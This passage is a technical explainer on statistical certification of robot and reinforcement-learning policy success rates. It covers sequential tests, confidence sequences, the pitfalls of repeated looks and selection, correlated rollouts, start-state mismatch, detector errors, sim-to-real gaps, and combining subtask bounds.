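Without the failure, the test would have accepted after 72 rollouts. Two failures in the first eight rollouts would have led to rejection. By Wald's approximation, a policy with p = 0.99 needs about 107 rollouts on average, compared with 181 for the fixed plan. Policies with p near 0.975 take longest because the effects of successes and failures on the test roughly cancel out. The test ends with probability 1, but it has no maximum length. A developer with a limited budget can stop at any point and make no claim, without increasing the risk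 of a wrong acceptance.

Checking the result after every rollout still keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a policy low. Every sequence of outcomes that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable for a policy with p = 0.99 as for one with p = 0.95. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 for the better policy, so they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%, for the worse one. A policy below 0.95 has an even smaller chance of passing.

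The 5.3% is slightly more than the 5% requested because Wald's thresholds are approximations. They ensure that the sum of the two error rates doesn't exceed α + β, but one of the rates may exceed its own limit. In practice, the error rates seldom exceed their limits. Legay and Delahaye repeat an example from Younes's thesis with nominal error rates of 20% and 10%, for which the theory guarantees only that the rates are at most 22.2% and 12.5%. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the observed rates were no higher than 17.5% and 8.2%. A developer who wants a guaranteed 5% limit on wrong acceptances can raise the upper threshold to 1/α = 20, which requires one more rollout in the example above.

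The test does not estimate p. Acceptance supports only the claim that p is at least 0.95, even if p is much higher.

### Why an ordinary bound fails when someone watches it

Recomputing the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound after every rollout and stopping once the lower bound L reaches 0.95 does not preserve the 95% confidence guarantee, because that guarantee assumes the number of rollouts was fixed in advance.

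A policy whose p is just below 0.95 has a 4.8% chance of starting with 59 successes, in which case L reaches 0.95 and the developer accepts it by mistake. That risk is within the allowance. But if the policy fails once in those 59 rollouts, the developer continues, and L reaches 0.95 at rollout 93 unless the policy fails again. After a second failure, the next chance to accept it by mistake comes at rollout 124, and further failures lead to later chances in the same way.

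| Rollout at which L can reach 0.95 | Failures allowed | Chance of a wrong acceptance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

By rollout 181, the real risk of a wrong acceptance is more than twice the stated risk, and it keeps rising. The developer keeps sampling until a lucky run makes the results look good enough, so each extra check can add wrong acceptances but can't remove any.

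Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the standard intervals, including Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding, can fail under repeated checking. For some values of p and a small enough α, an interval recomputed forever as samples accumulate will exclude the true p at some point with probability 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true value. The largest deviations shrink slightly more slowly than the interval's width, so the interval eventually misses p.

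A developer who wants an estimate usually stops at a target width instead, for example when the interval extends no more than 0.05 on either side. Although this rule doesn't depend on whether the result is favourable, the width still depends on the number of successes. In the crudest version, which uses the textbook normal interval, a success in the first rollout produces an interval of zero width, so sampling stops with an estimate of 100%. Chow and Robbins showed in the 1960s that the coverage of a procedure of this type approaches the intended level as the target width shrinks to zero. Budde and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee that coverage at any particular width. They calculated the coverage of 90% intervals with a target of 0.05 on either side, and for some values of p both the Chow-Robbins procedure and a version based on Clopper-Pearson fell below 90%.

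Most of the field's software stops this way. In the survey by Budde and colleagues, 5 of 8 tools have a sound default for a fixed number of runs, but only 2 of 10 have one for a target interval width. Those two, Plasma Lab and SBIP, calculate the number of runs in advance from the Hoeffding bound, which requires more runs than necessary. UPPAAL SMC uses the Clopper-Pearson interval in both cases. This is sound for a fixed sample but not for a target width, where the tool recomputes the interval until it is narrow enough. The count of 2 is a little harsh, because two more tools used methods by Chen that held up in the experiments and lack only a complete proof.

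### Planning the looks in advance

The most direct remedy is to calculate in advance how many rollouts are enough and ignore the results until they are all in. For a target interval width, the calculation must assume the least favourable count, which for Clopper-Pearson is successes in half the rollouts. This assumption gives the figure of 9,701 rollouts. The newer version of the MODES checker that Budde and colleagues describe takes a precomputed sample size of this sort.

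A policy worth certifying has a success probability p far from one half, and a two-stage scheme takes advantage of that. The developer allots part of the error allowance to a pilot, then uses the pilot's result to plan the main batch. Suppose 196 of 200 pilot rollouts succeed. At 99% confidence, p is then at least 0.943. For success rates in that range, a second batch of roughly 2,400 rollouts gives an interval of the desired width at 96% confidence. The two error allowances, 1% and 4%, add up to the permitted 5%. Planning the second batch from the pilot is valid because the batch's size is fixed before its first rollout.

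The developer can also plan several looks and divide α among them. If each of five preset sample sizes gets 1%, the chance that any of the five bounds is wrong is at most 5%, by the union bound. The number of looks can even be unlimited if the shares shrink fast enough. One scheme that Kueffner and colleagues test gives look i the share 6/(π²i²), so the first look gets 61% of α, the second 15%, the third 7%, and the shares add up to 100%.

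This treats the looks as unrelated, although the second reuses all the data from the first. Frey proposed a more exact correction, which calculates a single stricter level for all the looks so that the overall coverage is correct. According to Budde and colleagues, that calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 rollouts.

### A bound that holds at every moment

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each rollout, with the guarantee that they all contain the true success probability with probability at least 1 − α. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. A developer can check the interval after every rollout and stop for any reason, including a good result or running out of budget, without losing the guarantee.

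One of the constructions that Kueffner and colleagues use works by forecasting. Before each rollout, the developer forecasts the chance of success from the results so far. A simple rule is (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n rollouts, so the first forecast is 1/2, and after one success the next is 2/3. Every candidate value q for the success probability has a score M(q), which starts at 1. After each rollout the score changes as follows:

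- after a success, multiply M(q) by forecast/q
- after a failure, multiply M(q) by (1 − forecast)/(1 − q)

The score therefore measures how much better the forecasts have predicted the results than q has. Once M(q) reaches 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence, the developer discards q. The lower bound L is the bottom of the remaining range of candidates.

The guarantee depends on how M(p) behaves when p is the true success probability. A success has probability p and multiplies M(p) by forecast/p, while a failure has probability 1 − p and multiplies it by (1 − forecast)/(1 − p). The average factor is therefore forecast + (1 − forecast) = 1, whatever the forecast. M(p) thus behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler ever reaches 1/α coins is at most α. The argument for Wald's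 test proves this here too, because the sequences on which M(p) reaches 20 are at least 20 times as probable under the forecasts as under p. So with probability at least 95%, the true p is never discarded and no L in the entire series exceeds it.

For this forecasting rule, all the factors multiply out to

M(q) = 1 / ( (n + 1) × P(exactly s successes in n rollouts, if p = q) )

A candidate q thus survives as long as it gives the observed count a probability above α/(n + 1). If every rollout succeeds, the lower bound is

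L = ( α/(n + 1) )^(1/n)

Dividing α by n + 1 lets the developer look at any time, but it makes L lower than the fixed-sample formula, α^(1/n). After 100 flawless rollouts L is 0.927 instead of 0.9705, and after 300 it is 0.971 instead of 0.990. For 285 successes in 300, L is 0.892, compared with 0.924 for Clopper-Pearson. That is still higher than the fixed-sample Hoeffding bound of 0.879, which doesn't allow early looks. Because all the bounds hold simultaneously, the developer may keep the highest L seen so far, which would be invalid with a fixed-sample bound.

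The forecasts can follow any rule that uses only past results. If the developer forecasts 0.99 every time, the score of the candidate 0.95 equals Wald's ratio R. Wald's test is therefore a special case of the construction, tuned to one requirement (0.95) and one guess about the policy's success probability (0.99). This tuning saves many rollouts when the guess is about right, as the table shows for a policy that never fails.

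| Procedure at 95% confidence | Flawless rollouts needed to accept p ≥ 0.95 | When the developer may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, fixed sample | 59 | at one preset number |
| Wald's test, 0.95 against 0.99, threshold 20 | 73 | after any rollout |
| Clopper-Pearson, five looks at 1% each | 90 | at five preset numbers |
| Confidence sequence with the (s + 1)/(n + 2) forecast | 158 | after any rollout, for any p0 |

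When p0 is known before the first rollout, Wald's test is the better of the two methods that allow continuous monitoring. The confidence sequence is worth the extra rollouts when the requirement may still change, as it can in the labyrinth, where the optimiser reassigns each room's p0 whenever it switches to another route.

### Confidence sequences put to the test

Kueffner and colleagues study a model of states and actions in which the probability of each outcome is unknown, much like the high-level model of the labyrinth. They want to estimate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal to within a chosen precision. Existing programs simulate for a while, compute an interval for every unknown probability, solve the resulting model, and repeat if the answer is not precise enough. The paper identifies six earlier publications whose methods use the entire error allowance again in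 each round, which invalidates their proofs. One method from 2019 divided the allowance among the rounds, but a bug in its published code undid the division.

The experiments cover 20 methods on 16 models, with ten repetitions each and a time limit of 120 seconds per run. For every model, the researchers divide the number of samples a method needed by the fewest any method needed, then average these ratios across the models. A method that needed the fewest samples on every model would score 1. The forecasting construction described above scores 1.5. The lowest score, 1.3, belongs to a method that applies the same idea directly to the final answer, without first bounding each probability. Clopper-Pearson with a divided allowance and widely spaced looks scores 1.6, and the corrected 2019 method scores 50.

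The abstract presents this last figure as 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. That ratio compares the old method with whichever method was best on each model. Comparing the old method with the overall winner gives a ratio of about 38. The gain also combines several improvements, because the new program updates its answer after every sample and steers the simulation towards the parts of the model that matter. When the researchers gave the older repeat-until-precise scheme a Clopper-Pearson interval and a sensible division of the allowance, it scored 5.9. A fair estimate is therefore that the new program needs four or five times fewer samples than a well-built conventional one, which is still a large saving when each sample takes a robot several minutes.

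A separate comparison on single distributions measured how much precision is lost by keeping the bounds valid at every sample size. Each method used 100,000 samples and was compared with a Clopper-Pearson interval that uses the whole error allowance at one sample size. The best confidence sequences lost little precision. The best method overall sometimes gave even narrower bounds than the Clopper-Pearson interval, because it bounds the final value without first bounding the separate probabilities.

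### Comparing two robot policies

Robotics researchers face the stopping problem mostly when they compare a new policy with an old one. Samples are small because someone has to reset the scene by hand after each trial. If the result is inconclusive, it is natural to run a few more trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that doing this with a standard test is a form of p-hacking, which means searching until a result comes out significant by chance.

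STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies, requires the researcher to choose an error rate and a maximum number of trials in advance. A computer then works out whether to declare a winner or continue for every possible pair of success counts at every stage. It looks for the rule that stops soonest on average while keeping the risk of a false winner below the chosen error rate for every pair of equally good policies. In its developers' experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

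A second test from an overlapping team works more like the forecasting game. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, call it N-SCORE. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the test multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where scores lie between 0 and 1 and the stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, must be set before the trial. If the new policy is no better, the average factor is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality X reaches 1/α with probability at most α. With a stake of 0.5, a success for the new policy paired with a failure for the old one multiplies X by 1.5, and eight such pairs in a row are enough to pass 20.

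On simulated success-or-failure data, STEP needed 95 trials per policy on average and N-SCORE about 118, compared with 1,000 for a fixed design. STEP needs fewer trials there because it uses its entire error allowance, while tests based on Ville's inequality leave part of it unused. N-SCORE's advantage is that it also accepts partial credit. In a reanalysis of five simulated tasks from the Toyota Research Institute's study of large behaviour models, STEP used 1,280 of the 2,000 rollouts budgeted in the fixed design, and N-SCORE with partial credit used 598. On five hardware tasks with a budget of 500, the figures were 376 and 286. An older general-purpose betting method needed 604 rollouts on the simulated tasks and 260 on the hardware tasks with the same partial-credit data, so most of the saving comes from the richer scores and little from N-SCORE itself.

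Those savings don't carry over to a subtask requirement. With partial credit, the test shows that the new policy makes more progress on average, but a policy can do that while finishing the task less often. The formal theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* also misstates the guarantee. It limits the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better, which is the confusion Morey and colleagues named the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. *Beyond Binary Success* states the guarantee correctly in its problem statement: if the new policy is no better, the test declares it better with probability at most α.

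A correct comparison doesn't show that the better policy is good enough, since both may be poor. The same betting rule can check a policy against a required success probability of 0.95 if 0.95 replaces the old policy's score. A success then multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.05ξ and a failure by 1 − 0.95ξ, where ξ is the stake. With ξ = 0.842, the factors are 1.042 and 0.2, the same as in Wald's test of 0.95 against 0.99.

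## What must be true of the rollouts for the bound to hold?

Clopper-Pearson bounds, Wald's test and confidence sequences all assume that rollouts are independent and have the same probability of success. Whether 300 runs of a neural network in a simulator meet this assumption depends on how the developer chose the policy, separated the runs, drew the starting states, scored the outcomes and built the simulator. A mistake in any of these can push the lower bound L above the true success probability far more often than the confidence level allows, and some of these errors remain no matter how many rollouts the developer runs.

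### Choosing a policy because it scored well

The labyrinth experiments of Neary and colleagues alternate between training and testing. In the grid version, the program selects a subtask, trains its policy for 50,000 steps, runs it 300 times from entry states drawn uniformly at random, and enters the share of successes in the high-level model as the subtask's estimated success probability. Each subtask has a budget of 500,000 training steps, enough for ten of these cycles. After the tenth, the optimiser can no longer require a success probability above the subtask's latest estimate. The procedure ends once the task's success probability, calculated from the point estimates in the model, exceeds 0.95.

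Suppose a subtask needs a success probability of 0.95, but training has stalled and all ten versions of its policy have a success probability of only 0.94. A version appears to meet the requirement if it succeeds in at least 285 of 300 rollouts, which happens 27.9% of the time. If the ten tests are independent, the probability that at least one version appears to meet the requirement is 1 − 0.721¹⁰, or about 0.96.

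Using a lower bound instead of the point estimate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 300 rollouts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound reaches 0.95 at 292 successes. The table's last column shows the results of applying that threshold to policies just below the requirement.

| Versions tested | At least one point estimate reaches 0.95 (p = 0.94) | At least one L reaches 0.95 (p just below 0.95) |
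|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 81% | 16% |
| 10 | 96% | 29% |

Each test stays within the permitted 5% on its own, but ten together exceed it. Here every test has a fixed length and the developer chooses among finished tests, which is different from watching a single test and stopping it at a good moment.

The labyrinth algorithm also re-estimates only the subtask it has just trained, and the simple selection rule that Neary and colleagues suggest picks the subtask furthest below its requirement. An estimate that is too low by chance therefore leads to more training and a new test, while one that is too high can stay in the model unchecked.

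The simplest remedy is to freeze the chosen version and test it on fresh rollouts, excluding those used to select it. A policy with p = 0.94 then reaches L = 0.95 in only 0.6% of tests with 300 rollouts. But if the policy fails and the developer resumes training, the next final test counts as another attempt and needs its own share of α.

The alternative is to keep the original rollouts and divide α among the ten versions, as with planned looks at a single test. Each bound then uses α = 0.5%, and the developer may choose among the versions in any way. This raises the number of successes needed for L = 0.95 from 292 to 295 and lowers the bound for a record with no failures from 0.990 to 0.982. The correction works even if the ten tests are not independent, for example because they all used the same starting states.

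Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) separate selection from testing in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*. They select each neural controller on held-out validation states and give Hoeffding bounds for a fixed controller over independently drawn test episodes.

Everything that affects the policy's actions must stay fixed, including how it selects them. The networks in the grid labyrinth output a probability for each action. If a developer samples actions from those probabilities during the test but always takes the most probable action after deployment, the developer has tested a different policy from the one deployed.

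None of this undermines Neary and colleagues' view that rough estimates were sufficient for planning. In one version of the labyrinth, where the agent sees only images of its immediate surroundings, the policy for the upper lava room reached an estimated success rate of 0.94. The model predicted a task success probability of 0.91 for the route through the lava. The 95% interval for 282 successes in 300 extends up to 0.964, but using that value would raise the prediction only to about 0.93, so the uncertainty about that room would not have changed the decision to take the detour. A final judgment that the task meets its requirement allows much less error.

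### Rollouts that succeed or fail together

Rollouts are not independent if they share something that affects success. In a simulator this may be the seed, a starting number that determines the sequence of random events. If a developer runs ten parallel copies of a simulation with the same seed and software, 300 rollouts may contain only 30 different ones, each counted ten times. Rollouts may also share a scene, such as an arrangement of objects on a table. On a real robot, all runs in a session have the same calibration, lighting and floor.

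A policy that always fails in 5% of scenes and always succeeds in the rest has p = 0.95 for a randomly drawn scene. If a developer generates 30 random scenes and runs the policy ten times in each, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that all 300 rollouts succeed. The developer would then compute L = 0.990, even though p is only 0.95. If every rollout used a new scene, the chance of 300 successes would be less than one in a million.

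The usual way to describe this loss of information is the effective sample size, the number of independent rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate. Let n be the number of rollouts, m the number in each scene, and ρ the correlation between two outcomes from the same scene. If the scene has no influence, ρ is 0, and if the scene alone decides the outcome, ρ is 1. Each rollout is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the observed success rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore

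n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 30 scenes with ten rollouts each, a correlation of 0.05 leaves 207 effective rollouts out of 300, a correlation of 0.2 leaves 107, and a correlation of 1 leaves 30, one per scene.

Putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula does not give a sound bound. The calculation matches only the variance, and it requires a value for ρ, which the developer has to estimate from the same data. If every rollout succeeds, the developer cannot estimate ρ from them because there are no failures to check for clustering.

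A sound alternative is to decide in advance to count only one rollout from each scene. Thirty successes in 30 scenes give L = 0.905, and the other 270 rollouts do not raise it. When new scenes are easy to generate, as they often are in simulation, each rollout should therefore have its own scene. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a test procedure for policies that a customer can run but not inspect, follows this rule. It draws a new initial state and new random disturbances for every episode, and resets the simulator so that nothing carries over from the previous one.

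If new scenes are hard to obtain, several rollouts in each can still be worthwhile, provided the analysis has two levels. Schnitzer and colleagues sample tasks at random, where a task can be a whole environment with its own dynamics and starting conditions. They run the policy repeatedly in each task, compute a lower bound on performance for each, and combine these into a lower bound on the share of all tasks where the policy reaches a chosen performance. Their example, a row of grid cells where the chance of slipping varies from task to task, uses 250 sampled tasks with 1,000 rollouts each and a confidence level of 99%.

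That guarantee is about the fraction of scenes in which the policy is reliable enough, but it also implies a lower bound on the policy's overall success probability. If the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.98 in at least 97% of scenes, its overall success probability is at least 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.9506.

### Starting states in the test and in use

The theorem of Neary and colleagues requires a bound that holds from every entry state, but rollouts from uniformly drawn entry states only bound the average success probability over those states. In use, the agent starts a subtask wherever the preceding policy left it, and a policy that does well on average over one mix of entry states can do much worse over another.

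Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 0.99 from most entry states but only 0.85 from those near the edge. If the test samples entry states uniformly and 10% of them are near the edge, the average success probability is 0.976, and a lower bound of 0.97 holds. If the preceding policy leaves the agent near the edge 60% of the time, the success probability during the task is 0.906, and the same bound is wrong.

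The rolling-ball version of the labyrinth probably has this kind of mismatch. A subtask ends as soon as the ball comes within the distance and speed limits that also define entry to the next one. At that moment the ball has normally only just come within one of the limits, apart from any change within a single time step, so the next policy usually starts with the ball close to the distance limit or the speed limit. Under uniform sampling, only about a third of starting states are within 10% of either limit.

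A subtask's entry conditions can also be wider than the exit conditions of the subtask before it. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) applies the same framework to the Warthog, a wheeled ground robot. A subtask may begin within 3 metres of a given point and 0.5 radians of a given heading, but the preceding subtask must end within 1 metre and 0.4 radians. A policy can therefore take over from the preceding one in only about 9% of the states its entry conditions allow (one ninth of the area times four fifths of the headings).

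They ran each policy 100 times in simulation from uniformly drawn entry states, so only about nine of those rollouts started where the robot would take over in practice. Nine successes in nine rollouts give L = 0.72. The estimate was too low if those central states are easier than the rest, which may well be true, but it could also be much too high. In the worst case, all the failures come from the 9% of entry states where the robot takes over, and an average failure rate of 1% becomes about 11% in use.

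This worst case follows from a general rule. If no entry state is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in the test. The rule gives a sound bound when someone can justify a value of c.

A developer can also run the preceding subtasks first and start each rollout from the state they produce. The average success rate over those rollouts is the one that matters for that route. However, this approach loses some of the modularity of subtasks, because retraining an earlier policy or changing the route changes the mix of starting states and invalidates the estimate. The proof also assumes that a subtask's policy acts only on what it has observed since it took over, so a network with memory must start each subtask with that memory cleared, as it would at the start of a test.

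If the entry conditions consist of a few distinct states, the developer can test each one separately and divide α among them. With ten states, showing that each has a success probability of at least 0.99 takes 528 rollouts per state without a failure, compared with 299 in total for the average over all ten. A continuous set of entry states can't be tested one by one. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that the subtask always fails from 1% of entry states, or that it fails 10% of the time from 10% of them. The two-level method of Schnitzer and colleagues can bound the share of entry states with high failure rates but cannot show that there are none.

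These mismatches matter most when developers reuse estimates, as Neary and colleagues do when they move trained policies to labyrinths with the same rooms in a different order. The ball may then enter a room from a different neighbour, at a different speed or angle. In one of the new labyrinths, the composed system's measured success rate matched the prediction. This suggests that the mix of starting states had little effect there, though it could have more effect in other arrangements.

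Clement and colleagues sample starting states only from those for which a conventional optimiser finds a feasible solution. This makes the comparison between controllers fair, but their statistical bounds do not cover the excluded states.

### Counting failures as successes

A program usually decides whether a rollout succeeded, and it can be wrong. Suppose a detector recognises every success but also accepts 20% of failures. For a policy with p = 0.90, the recorded success rate tends towards 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.92. With 276 recorded successes in 300 rollouts, L is about 0.89, which is still below the true p. With 9,200 in 10,000, L is about 0.915, which is too high, because L approaches 0.92 instead of p as the number of rollouts grows.

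To correct the error, the developer needs to know how often the detector is wrong. Let r be the true long-run rate of recorded successes, a the share of failures that the detector accepts, and b the share of successes that it rejects. Then r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, and solving for p gives

p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this is (0.92 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.90.

To get a lower bound, the developer can set b to zero, which never raises the result, and use a lower bound on r and an upper bound on a. If each of these two bounds has a 2.5% risk of error, the total risk is at most 5%. Suppose people review 100 genuine failures and find that the detector accepted 20. The upper bound on a is then 0.292. If the detector records 9,200 successes in 10,000 rollouts, the lower bound on r is 0.914, and the formula gives L = 0.88.

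The correction requires checking many rollouts by hand because good policies rarely fail. At p = 0.90, finding 100 genuine failures means checking about 1,000 rollouts. If 900 of those are genuine successes, the 1,000 checked rollouts give L = 0.883 without the detector or the other 9,000 rollouts. Collecting failures from an earlier, worse version of the policy would be quicker, but the detector may be better or worse at recognising the kinds of failure that remain after training.

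Training can also make the detector's errors more common. Neary and colleagues reward a policy for reaching the exit condition, which is also how they define success. If the same faulty detector supplies both the reward and the score, training favours behaviour that triggers false detections. A false success also hands control to the next policy too early, possibly outside its entry conditions. Neary and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that each subtask ends exactly when the agent first reaches an exit. That is reasonable when the program has access to the agent's exact state. In the experiment with images, the agent doesn't have access to its exact state, and they still assume that subtasks end correctly.

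Even a perfect detector is of little use if the definition of success is incomplete. GS and colleagues tested a simulated car for 10,000 episodes and counted no task failures, but in 1,952 of those episodes the car exceeded its safety budget, a limit on the total penalty for unsafe behaviour. If success requires both finishing the task and staying within the budget, the failure rate is 19.5%. Conversely, if success requires only safety, a policy that ends every episode immediately may never fail. The labyrinth's definition covers both reaching the exit and avoiding the lava.

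### When the simulator is wrong

Even if the rollouts satisfy all the conditions so far, they may describe only the simulator. For example, Neary and colleagues trained policies for the Warthog robot in a fast simulator that modelled its physics but provided its exact position and velocity. They then tested the policies in a slower simulator that included the robot's real control software and estimated its position from noisy measurements, and finally on the robot itself.

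In the fast simulator, one of the policies for the first route had an estimated success rate of 0.90, below the required 0.95, and further training raised the estimate to 1.00. Five runs in the slower simulator and four on the real robot followed almost identical paths.

The researchers then blocked the route with a barricade, and the framework selected a new route around the other side of a building. The new combination of policies succeeded in all five runs in the slower simulator. On the real robot, one policy never reached the required heading, probably because the simulator did not accurately model how the robot turns on loose gravel. The researchers relaxed the required headings for that subtask and retrained its policy along with those for the two neighbouring subtasks, after which the robot completed the route consistently.

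Five successes in five runs give L = 0.55, which is weak evidence even about the simulator. Even five million runs would not have revealed the problem with the gravel, because a confidence bound from simulated rollouts applies only to the success probability in simulation. If the real probability is known to be at most d lower than the simulated one, L − d is a valid bound for the real robot, but establishing d requires evidence from outside the simulator.

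A few real runs are enough to detect a large discrepancy between simulated and real success rates. A policy that fails at least half the time on the real robot has at most about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Detecting a small discrepancy takes many more real runs, so some methods combine a few real runs with many simulated ones.

Another approach is to vary the simulator and test whether the policy still works. GS and colleagues add noise to the policy's observations and actions, and also change the physics. They run 10,000 episodes per setting and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate, with an overall confidence level of 90% for each grid of settings. The policy passes a setting if this bound is at most 5%, or equivalently if L is at least 0.95. The table shows results for the simulated car with a policy trained to limit safety violations.

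| Condition | Observed failure rate | Upper bound | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 4.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Gaussian noise in actions, 10% | 4.4% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Mass and friction both 25% lower | 5.3% | 5.8% | No |
| Uniform noise in observations, 5% | 56.2% | 57.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise in observations, 5% | 74.1% | 75.1% | No |

This policy fails when its observations contain errors, but a substantial change in the physics hardly affects it. The Warthog's fast simulator assumed perfect observations, yet its policies coped with noisy ones in the slower simulator, and one of them then failed because of the ground surface. Which disturbance is dangerous depends on the policy, so a developer can't safely test only one.

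The difference between the first two rows is well within chance, so it isn't evidence that noise in the actions makes the car safer. GS and colleagues tested the undisturbed condition again in two other sets of experiments and observed failure rates of 4.8% and 4.6%. With a true rate so close to the limit, whether a setting passes depends largely on chance. A setting that passes still has the stated guarantee, but one that doesn't pass may be just as safe.

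GS and colleagues present the settings that pass as a region of safe operation, but their correction for multiple tests covers only the points they tested. The statistics don't rule out a higher failure rate between two neighbouring points, although a sudden jump may be physically unlikely. If conditions in use are a mixture of tested settings, the overall failure rate is at most the highest upper bound among those settings. A condition outside the grid, such as loose gravel when the developer has varied only sensor noise, has no bound. GS and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the procedure in a real deployment.

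## How do several subtask bounds combine into one bound for the task?

The detour through the labyrinth consists of five subtasks in sequence. By the composition theorem, the task's success probability is at least the product of the five subtasks' success probabilities. Multiplying five lower bounds therefore gives a lower bound for the task, provided all five are correct. At 95% confidence, each bound may be too high in 5% of repetitions, so if the five tests are independent, the chance that all five bounds are correct can be as low as 0.95⁵, or 77%.

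*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) makes the same point about two components tested at 90% confidence, where the argument guarantees only 0.9² = 81% coverage. The product's actual coverage can be higher, because bounds well below their true values can offset one that is slightly too high. But a sound method needs a proof that its coverage reaches the stated level, which this argument doesn't provide.

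Suppose a developer runs each of the five policies 300 times and wants to show, with 95% confidence overall, that the task succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95. In the first case no rollout fails, and in the second each policy fails three times. In both cases, assume that each policy's success probability is the same from every entry state.

With no failures, each subtask's 95% confidence bound is 0.990, and the product of these bounds is 0.951. The task seems to pass, but this reasoning supports only 77% confidence that it does.

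### Dividing the error allowance

If there are k subtasks, the developer can keep the chance that any bound is wrong to at most α by computing each bound with an error allowance of α/k. This follows from the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, here k × α/k = α. The sum can be too large but never too small, because it counts a repetition once for each bound that is wrong. With five subtasks and α = 5%, each bound has an error allowance of 1%, so the developer computes it at 99% confidence. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction.

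With no failures in any of the 1,500 rollouts, each subtask's bound is 0.01^(1/300) = 0.985, and the product is 0.926, which is below 0.95. With three failures in each subtask, each bound is 0.967 and the product is 0.845.

If the five tests are independent and each bound has confidence c, all five bounds are correct with probability at least c⁵, so c only has to be 0.95^(1/5) ≈ 0.9898 instead of 0.99. This raises the product for the flawless record from 0.9261 to 0.9264. The gain is small because the union bound overcounts only the repetitions in which two or more bounds are wrong, and those are rare.

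The shares of α can differ, as long as the developer sets them before seeing the results. If every rollout succeeds, the product of the bounds is highest when each share is inversely proportional to its subtask's number of rollouts. For example, if one subtask has only 100 rollouts and the other four have 300 each, equal shares give a product of 0.898. Giving the first subtask 2.14% and the others 0.71% each raises the product to 0.901.

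The main weakness of this approach, which a cleverer division can't remove, is that it combines five pessimistic values as if they could easily occur together. A policy with p = 0.985 has a 1% chance of 300 successes in a row, so five such policies have a chance of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, of producing the developer's 1,500 successes. The data practically rule out this combination, yet it determines the bound of 0.926.

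### One bound for the whole product

A better bound comes from treating the five tests as evidence about the product itself. The developer can combine the first rollout of each subtask into one imaginary run of the task, the second rollouts into another, and so on, which makes 300 imaginary runs. Each succeeds if all five of its rollouts succeed. If all the rollouts are independent, this happens with probability

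R = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If no rollout fails, all 300 imaginary runs succeed, which has probability R³⁰⁰. This depends only on the product R and not on how the risk is spread over the subtasks. Setting it equal to α gives the same formula as for a single policy:

L = α^(1/n) = 0.05^(1/300) = 0.990

The flawless record therefore does meet the 0.95 requirement at 95% confidence, by a wide margin. Nothing has changed except the calculation.

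When the subtasks have different numbers of rollouts, the smallest number determines the bound. If four subtasks have 300 flawless rollouts and the fifth has 100, only 100 imaginary runs are complete, and L = 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705. Li proves that this is the best possible value for this record. If m is the smallest number of rollouts, the chance of a flawless record is at most Rᵐ, and it equals Rᵐ when only the subtask with m rollouts can fail. More rollouts of the other four subtasks wouldn't raise the bound, because the fifth could still have a success probability of 0.9705.

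Three failures in each of the five subtasks make 15 in total. If the subtasks have 15 or fewer failures in total, at most 15 of the 300 imaginary runs fail (fewer if two failures fall in the same run). Five policies whose success probabilities have product R are therefore no more likely to have 15 or fewer failures in total than a single policy with success probability R is in 300 rollouts. This makes the Clopper-Pearson bound for 285 successes in 300, which is 0.924, a valid bound for the product too.

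| Method | No failures | Three failures in each subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Product of point estimates | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Product of five 95% bounds (no proof of 95% confidence) | 0.951 | 0.878 |
| Union bound, 99% for each subtask | 0.926 | 0.845 |
| Joint bound from total failures | 0.990 | 0.924 |

With 15 failures, none of the bounds reaches 0.95, although the product of the point estimates does. A single policy needs 292 successes in 300 for L to reach 0.95, so the joint bound supports the task-level claim if the five subtasks have at most eight failures in total.

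Unlike the union bound, the joint bound requires the tests of different subtasks to be independent. Suppose all five tests use the same 300 random scenes, and all five policies fail in the same 0.5% of scenes. Each has p = 0.995, so the product is 0.975. There is a 22% chance that none of the 300 scenes causes a failure, in which case the developer would compute L = 0.990, above the true product. With separate scenes for each subtask, the chance of no failures in any test would be about one in 2,000.

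### Buehler's method and the ranking of outcomes

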